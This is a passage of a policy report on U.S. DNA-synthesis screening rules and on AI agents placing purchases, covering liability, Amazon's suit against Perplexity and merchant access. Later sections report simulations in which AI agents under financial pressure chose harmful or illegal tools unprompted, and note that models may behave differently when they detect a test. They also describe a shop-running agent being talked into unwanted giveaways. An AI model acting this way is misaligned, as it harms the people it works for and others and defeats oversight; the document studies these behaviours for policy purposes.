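During this gap, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, organised a public appeal to Congress. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) gives the full text. It asks Congress to require companies to check sequences, verify customers and keep records of their orders. It also covers manufacturers of the machines that make DNA. The letter urges Congress to act in the current session and suggests that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

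FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. AI companies give up little by supporting a duty that falls on another industry. The DNA makers' signatures are better evidence that the duty is workable, because DNA makers would have to carry it out. They also have a commercial reason to want it, since companies that already screen compete with others that avoid the cost.

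The letter says that the evidence on present AI risks is mixed, but that AI systems are improving fast and could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. It adds that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That is sensible, because scientists and governments worried about synthetic DNA long before today's AI models existed.

### The policy of November 2026

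The new national policy is still tied to federal funding, but has much closer checks on compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers must use a NIST-verified screener for their orders, check who is buying, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, also identifies the move from self-attestation to verification as the main change.

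Recipients of federal money who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so it has not yet changed what most suppliers do and nobody can evaluate its results.

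It also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. In a report in *Science*, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt says he hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers. NTI prefers a law that requires them to.

Foreign companies may also screen orders if they want American business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. IFP gives the example of a German provider that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. One company is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand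 are also working on their own rules.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 29 January 2026. The bill would order the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules on the security of DNA synthesis. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, the bill covers companies that sell to US customers and sets up audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get past the checks. These provisions would address the narrow reach of a funding condition and the weakness of self-attestation.

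The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. A House bill on the same subject followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. Both were still pending on 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In September, members of a House group on biotechnology said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1. Congress is therefore unlikely to meet the open letter's request for a law this session.

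A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced further in Congress. The House passed it in July, and it is now with a Senate committee. It would have NIST develop screening standards and, according to BillTrack50, authorise $5 million a year for the work from 2027 to 2031. It would mainly improve the tools and standards that the new policy relies on.

### Cost, privacy and benchtop machines

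Cost is the most common reason companies give for not screening. IFP rejects this objection for sequence checks, because free software exists, but accepts it for customer verification. Stewart notes that typical screening produces many false alarms, which people must review at considerable expense. Screening also adds to the public sector's work and expenses. The bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, and Esvelt expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have much more work.

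A British analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. That works out to a yearly cost of about £60 million and a yearly benefit of about £210 million. The cost estimate is more reliable because it is based on things that companies already do. The benefit depends on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is and how much screening would reduce that chance, and neither has been measured. Even so, the policy would still cover its cost if the benefit were only 30% of the estimate.

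Screening also affects privacy, because an order can reveal unpublished research or an unannounced product. The new policy requires order records to be kept for at least eight years, while European sellers of explosives precursors keep theirs for 18 months. Investigators may need the older records to trace a pathogen years after the sale. But verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If they reported every flag in the invented example, the FBI would receive about 1,000 harmless orders along with the nine or ten dangerous ones. Rules on who may read these reports, and when to delete the harmless ones, would make the loss of privacy easier to justify. NIST plans to test secure ways to transfer order data.

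The pressure to share data will probably grow. Developers have begun work on a clearinghouse that would compare orders across the industry, much like the one in the American opioid settlement. It would help investigators see patterns that no single seller could, but it would also gather sensitive information in one place.

Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, are harder to control than mail orders because no company ships the finished product. The new policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. It also encourages manufacturers to buy back machines already in use or accept them as trade-ins. IFP considers it far easier to build screening in now than to refit thousands of machines later, and says that cryptographic methods can make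 screening work even offline. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall objects that rules on synthetic DNA do not cover every way to modify a pathogen. She supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on other parts of the biological supply chain, including contract laboratories, and say they would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it less effective. For now, the 2026 policy is a clear improvement on self-attestation. A law that covered every supplier would do more than making screening software more accurate, because some companies do not use the software.

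## Purchases made by AI agents

Opioid distributors, chemical sellers and DNA companies all check orders. Until recently, people placed nearly all of those orders, but AI agents can now place them too. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, cites network data in which automated page visits triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. The data cover visits, not sales, but they show how quickly people have started using software to visit websites for them.

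Having an AI agent place an order weakens a control only if the control relied on something that is lost when a person no longer places the order themselves. Following a purchase from the instruction to the payment helps identify what is lost.

### Three ways to buy

The most direct way for an AI agent to buy something is through a browser. The agent opens the merchant's website, reads the page and presses the same buttons a person would. Perplexity, an AI company, offers such an agent, the Assistant, which works inside its Comet browser on the user's own computer. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes a court's description of how the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Other agents run on a virtual computer that belongs to the AI company.

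A merchant can also build an interface for agents, which then exchange data with the shop instead of reading its pages. Wu (2026) gives two examples in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. Shopify's Agentic Storefronts let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets a merchant sell through an agent and remain the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale. But ordinary websites still matter. In March 2026 the provider of one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout and returned buyers to the merchant's own checkout.

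Payment protocols address a different problem, which is proving what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's authorisation in cryptographically signed "mandates", one for the customer's intent and one for the contents of the cart. The merchant signs the checkout it offers, and the specification describes how to combine these documents in a dispute. Card networks have added their own ways to identify agents and record what a customer authorised.

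A signature makes it hard for either side to deny later what it signed, but it does not prove that the cart matched the customer's request. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that signatures exist only where the merchant has adopted the protocol.

### What each party sees

| Party | What it sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The account, the order and the requests that reach its website | The instruction that the user gave the agent |
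| Card network or payment processor | The amount, merchant, time and payment status, and in newer schemes the agent and what the shopper authorised | The reason for the purchase |
| AI company | The user's instruction and, in Perplexity's case, screenshots of the shop | The seller's records of the customer |

This division makes diversion harder to prevent. The AI company is best placed to know why the user wants the product, but the law requires the seller to check the buyer, and the seller never sees the user's instruction. The payment record can help investigators trace a purchase afterwards, but the card network cannot judge whether a customer needs a chemical.

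### Who is liable

When a user asks an AI agent to buy something, existing rules are fairly clear about who is responsible. Agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because a program cannot hold rights or duties. Wu explains that responsibility then falls on the user or the AI company, depending on which of them the agent was acting for. A company that used a customer's account for its own purposes would be responsible for that. The merchant of record is still the seller, so it presumably keeps any duty to check a licence before supplying a restricted chemical.

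Criminal law is less helpful when an agent buys something that nobody requested. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, or meant to further a crime. Knowledge or wilfulness is hard to prove against a developer because AI systems are unpredictable, and intent to further a crime is hard to prove because the systems have many lawful uses. Krook described the same responsibility gap for hired workers, but when an agent makes the purchase itself, there may be no worker to question.

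European AI law does not fill the gap yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act. However, most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and agents do not necessarily fall into that category. Legislators have also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, although a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models includes extensive measures against it. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each knows only part of what the agent may do.

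### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether a seller can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts to browse and buy without identifying itself as an AI agent. The customers had asked it to use their accounts, but Amazon's terms of service did not allow this. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

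On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had permitted it. She relied on an earlier case in which a rival social network needed permission from Facebook as well as its users once Facebook had objected.

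Perplexity appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others filed a brief supporting Perplexity, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another. The institute's statement, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, says its brief urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. They found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, so they did not decide whether Perplexity had permission. On the evidence before them, Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the claim under California law failed for the same reasons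 and that the case went back to the lower court.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

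The ruling concerns only Amazon's chance of winning and does not end the case. The judges left open whether a company's control over its agent could, on different evidence, amount to entering a platform's servers. That question matters for agents that run on the AI company's own computers.

Wu argues that where the software runs is a poor test. He would presume that an AI company inherits its user's permission unless the agent has stopped acting for the user and started acting for the company. One objection is that the platform never sees the user's instruction, so it cannot tell whom the agent was acting for. Wu replies that the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain further evidence during a lawsuit. That works for a commercial dispute between two large companies, but a lawsuit takes far too long to help a seller decide whether to fill a single order.

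The presumption would do little harm for regulated goods, because an agent could inherit only the permission its user has. Someone without a licence for a restricted chemical has no right to buy it, so they cannot pass that right to an agent. Under the ruling, sellers can still refuse agents by suspending accounts, blocking automated traffic and enforcing their terms of service as contracts. Amazon was trying to stop an agent from doing ordinary shopping, and the decision does not require anyone to sell a dangerous product to an agent.

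### What merchants' websites allow

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI published their benchmark in October 2026. It compares shops on a fixed task, whereas most such tests compare agents in a fixed shop. It covers whether an agent can reach an offer, whether the published terms settle a particular purchase, and whether anyone could later prove what the agent agreed to.

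They visited sites with three kinds of client. The first was a simple program that fetches pages, and the second was a browser that runs without a visible window. Both identified themselves as automated and named their operator. The third was a person's ordinary browser, operated by an AI assistant while the person approved each step.

The full assessment covered four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. Three blocked both announced clients from the pages that showed their offers, but the browser with a person present could read those pages at all three. In a wider survey of 555 sites, neither announced client could read the home page at 105 sites (19 per cent). The share was 8 per cent for sports and venue sites, 29 per cent for retailers and 43 per cent for the 35 travel sites.

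Agents that gained access to a store often could not determine what a purchase would cost. None of the four full assessments confirmed that an offer met the buyer's conditions, because each merchant left the total price or a refund term unclear. Only 18 of 330 merchants with online stores published enough information for an agent to work out the full cost.

The scoring method separates a bad result from a missing one. Let $L$ be the weighted share of tests that a merchant passed and $C$ the share that the researchers could settle at all. The score and its possible range are

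$$S = 100\,\frac{L}{C}, \qquad 100L \;\le\; S_{\text{true}} \;\le\; 100\,(L + 1 - C).$$

Two merchants scored 50 and would tie in a ranking by score alone, but one score was much less certain than the other. The researchers could settle 90 per cent of the tests for the first merchant, so its true score lay between 45 and 55. They could settle only 15 per cent for the second, because a barrier hid nearly everything, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5.

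The most useful finding for diversion controls is that, at the moment of decision, an agent's only evidence for any term it could establish was its own record of what it had seen. None of the four merchants offered a signed statement of its terms before the purchase. The researchers stopped before checkout, and a completed order may well leave better evidence, such as a confirmation from the seller, the processor's record or a courier's scan.

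In this pilot, each full assessment rests on one visit from Ontario, and a single AI assistant judged the results. The researchers did not look at regulated goods, and their results do not show that refusing agents prevents any harm. They did find that many sites turn software away because it identifies itself, which gives developers a reason to leave the identification out. One proposed remedy is for agents to sign their requests, so that sites can admit the agents they trust and refuse the rest.

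### A simulated economy under pressure

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports three connected simulation experiments at ETH Zurich on whether AI agents would buy something illegal. This is a separate question from whether a shop would let them in. The first experiment put agents in charge of small businesses in a supply chain, to see whether ordinary coordination failures would lose money. The second gave agents whose businesses were losing money a choice of tools for recovering it. The third used a simulated checkout to measure how readily browser agents complete a transaction whose illicit context the interface hides.

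The full study covers 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. Many of the simulated businesses went bankrupt, and the researchers found that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it chooses them. The solutions agents found were often harmful. In December 2026, the researchers repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two altered to remove their trained refusals.

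In the first two experiments, nobody told the agents to break the law. Their goal was to make money, and the pressure to break the law came from running the business. If real agents behave the same way, some harmful orders will come from users who wanted nothing illegal, and asking the account holder about those orders could stop them.

The checkout experiment puts the agent in much the same position as an unwitting intermediary. Even a well-trained agent has no reason to refuse a transaction if it does not recognise what the transaction is for. A licence requirement at the point of sale applies whatever the agent believes, but the same uninformed agent would answer a question about the buyer's purpose. That check may therefore fail along with the model's safeguards.

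The experiments cannot establish how often this happens outside a simulation. The researchers chose how much pressure to apply and which tools to offer, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. The simulated checkout also had no real seller, goods or delivery, so the experiments provide evidence about an agent's own restraint but cannot show how many orders a pharmacist, a licence check or a courier would have stopped.

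Agents running real shops have caused less serious problems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better there, but at the offices of The Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. No one was hurt, and the setting encouraged pranks, but the goods and money were real, and people easily talked the agent into transactions its owner would not have wanted.

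### Restrictions, deliveries and inspections

If the law bans private individuals from buying a chemical, or requires them to hold a licence, the same rule applies when their software places the order. The European regulation on explosives precursors already lets online sellers have the licence inspected on delivery, and a courier can do this without knowing how the customer placed the order.

Inspection in transit is equally unaffected, because software can order a parcel but cannot carry it.

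Someone still has to apply such a restriction, and a checkout designed for speed may leave little time for a licence check. The simplest safeguard would be to exclude restricted goods from agent checkout. An agent could search for the product and compare prices, but the customer would have to complete the purchase in person or on the seller's own site, where the seller makes its usual checks. This seems practical, because a large assistant has already handed ordinary purchases back to merchants' own checkouts. There seems to be no published trial of such a rule for restricted goods, so its effect on diversion is unknown.

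Excluding AI agents from purchases would mainly stop orders that the customer never wanted, as would checking the order with the account holder. A customer with a harmful purpose would complete the purchase himself, and the seller would have to stop him as it would any other buyer.

### Checks on the buyer

Orders placed by software weaken customer verification more, because the seller has no conversation in which to notice that a customer is nervous or confused. However, most of this weakening happened when shops moved online, and an agent's order adds little to it compared with an ordinary web order.

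Buying through an AI agent adds doubt about who is responsible for the order. An agent that identifies itself names its operator, which may be an AI company with millions of users, but the seller of a regulated product needs the customer's name. One remedy is to require a named person to accept responsibility for each such order. An opinion piece in TechRadar, *AI agents now commit and conceal cybercrimes on their own*, proposes tying high-risk actions to verifiable credentials that show who delegated them. It offers no evidence that this works, but the idea fits what the older controls need, since a licence is also a credential that belongs to a particular person.

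Knowing a buyer's name does not show whether they need the product. Without a conversation with the buyer, sellers could rely on evidence from outside the order, such as a licence or a registered trade, much as DNA companies look up a customer's publications. There may be no such evidence for products that anyone is allowed to buy, in which case the check on need would remain weak.

### Limits and records

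Purchase limits work as long as the seller counts purchases by customer. A seller that counts by agent or session can't tell how much one person has bought, so these limits also require each order to be tied to a named person. Counting a person's purchases across sellers would require shared records, like those planned for the opioid settlement's Clearinghouse.

Record-keeping is the one function of these controls that agents might improve. A cash purchase in a shop leaves very little record. An agent's purchase may leave a signed mandate, a payment processor's record and the AI company's log of the original instruction. From these, an investigator could learn what the customer asked for as well as what he bought, which would be especially useful when the customer says that the agent acted on its own. This requires companies to keep the logs and the police to be able to obtain them, and merchants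 have only begun to adopt the protocols.

Payments outside the card networks offer less accountability. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, a 2025 position paper, argues that blockchain payments create new routes to harm because no authority controls them, nobody can reverse them, they don't require a legal name, and they let parties trade without trusting each other. Sellers of regulated goods could accept only payments that identify the payer.

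### Reports of suspicious orders

Reports based on the order itself work as before, since a quantity that makes no sense for a household is just as suspicious when software requests it. AgPurchases by agents cause more problems for reports based on the buyer's behaviour, partly because sellers used to watch for automation itself. Davison (2026), in *‘Prove you're human’ is the wrong security question in agentic commerce*, reports that Judy Winn, head of information security at the payment company Peach Payments, believes payment security treated bots as the enemy for twenty years and shopping agents have overturned this assumption.

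The arithmetic supports her. Suppose that a seller treats every automated order as suspicious. Let $d$ be the share of dangerous orders that are automated and $h$ the share of harmless ones. Learning that an order is automated changes the odds that it is dangerous as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{d}{h}.$$

If software places 20 per cent of dangerous orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones, learning that software placed an order multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by twenty. Once software also places 20 per cent of harmless orders, automation no longer helps the seller identify dangerous ones, and a seller who flags every automated order will flag 20 per cent of harmless orders instead of 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but software's share of harmless orders is bound to rise as more people use agents to shop.

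Agent identification could restore some of the lost information. A seller that knows which orders come from agents can compare them and notice when one agent's orders suddenly change. If the AI company can confirm that a particular customer authorised an order, the seller can concentrate on the orders that nobody will confirm. However, identification cannot reveal a harmful purpose, because a well-known agent with a valid signature can still carry out a harmful instruction.

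The other remedy is for sellers to share reports with each other. The AI company would be a useful participant because it knows what the agent was told to do. As with the DEA's suspicious-order reports, sharing would achieve little unless somebody read the reports.

### What the remedies would cost

Identification and shared reports harm privacy most. A record that links a named person to an instruction, a shop and a purchase can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a political interest. An AI company that receives screenshots may see much more of a customer's account than the purchase requires. If sellers shared such records, they would need rules on access and deletion, as reports of DNA orders do.

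The main objection to letting sellers decide which agents to recognise is that they could use this power to shut out competitors. Wu points out that while Amazon was trying to keep Perplexity's agent out, it was running its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites. A large platform could claim that it was excluding a rival for safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was true. An open standard for identification, with published reasons for refusing an agent, would make anticompetitive exclusions harder to hide.

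The burden on lawful buyers depends on how many products a rule covers. Customers who cannot easily use a website may depend on an agent, and Wu groups shopping agents with password managers and accessibility tools. If every purchase required a verified identity, these customers would face an extra obstacle even when buying products such as shampoo, where diversion is not a problem. The same requirement would affect few people if it applied only to restricted chemicals and similar goods, and many of those buyers already have to show a licence.

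This is a reason to match the remedy to the product. Excluding the most dangerous goods from agent checkout would cause little inconvenience, because people rarely buy them and the law already requires a check. Naming a responsible person is reasonable for products whose sales sellers must already record. For everything else, agent identification should probably stay voluntary, and sites could encourage it by admitting agents that identify themselves instead of blocking them.
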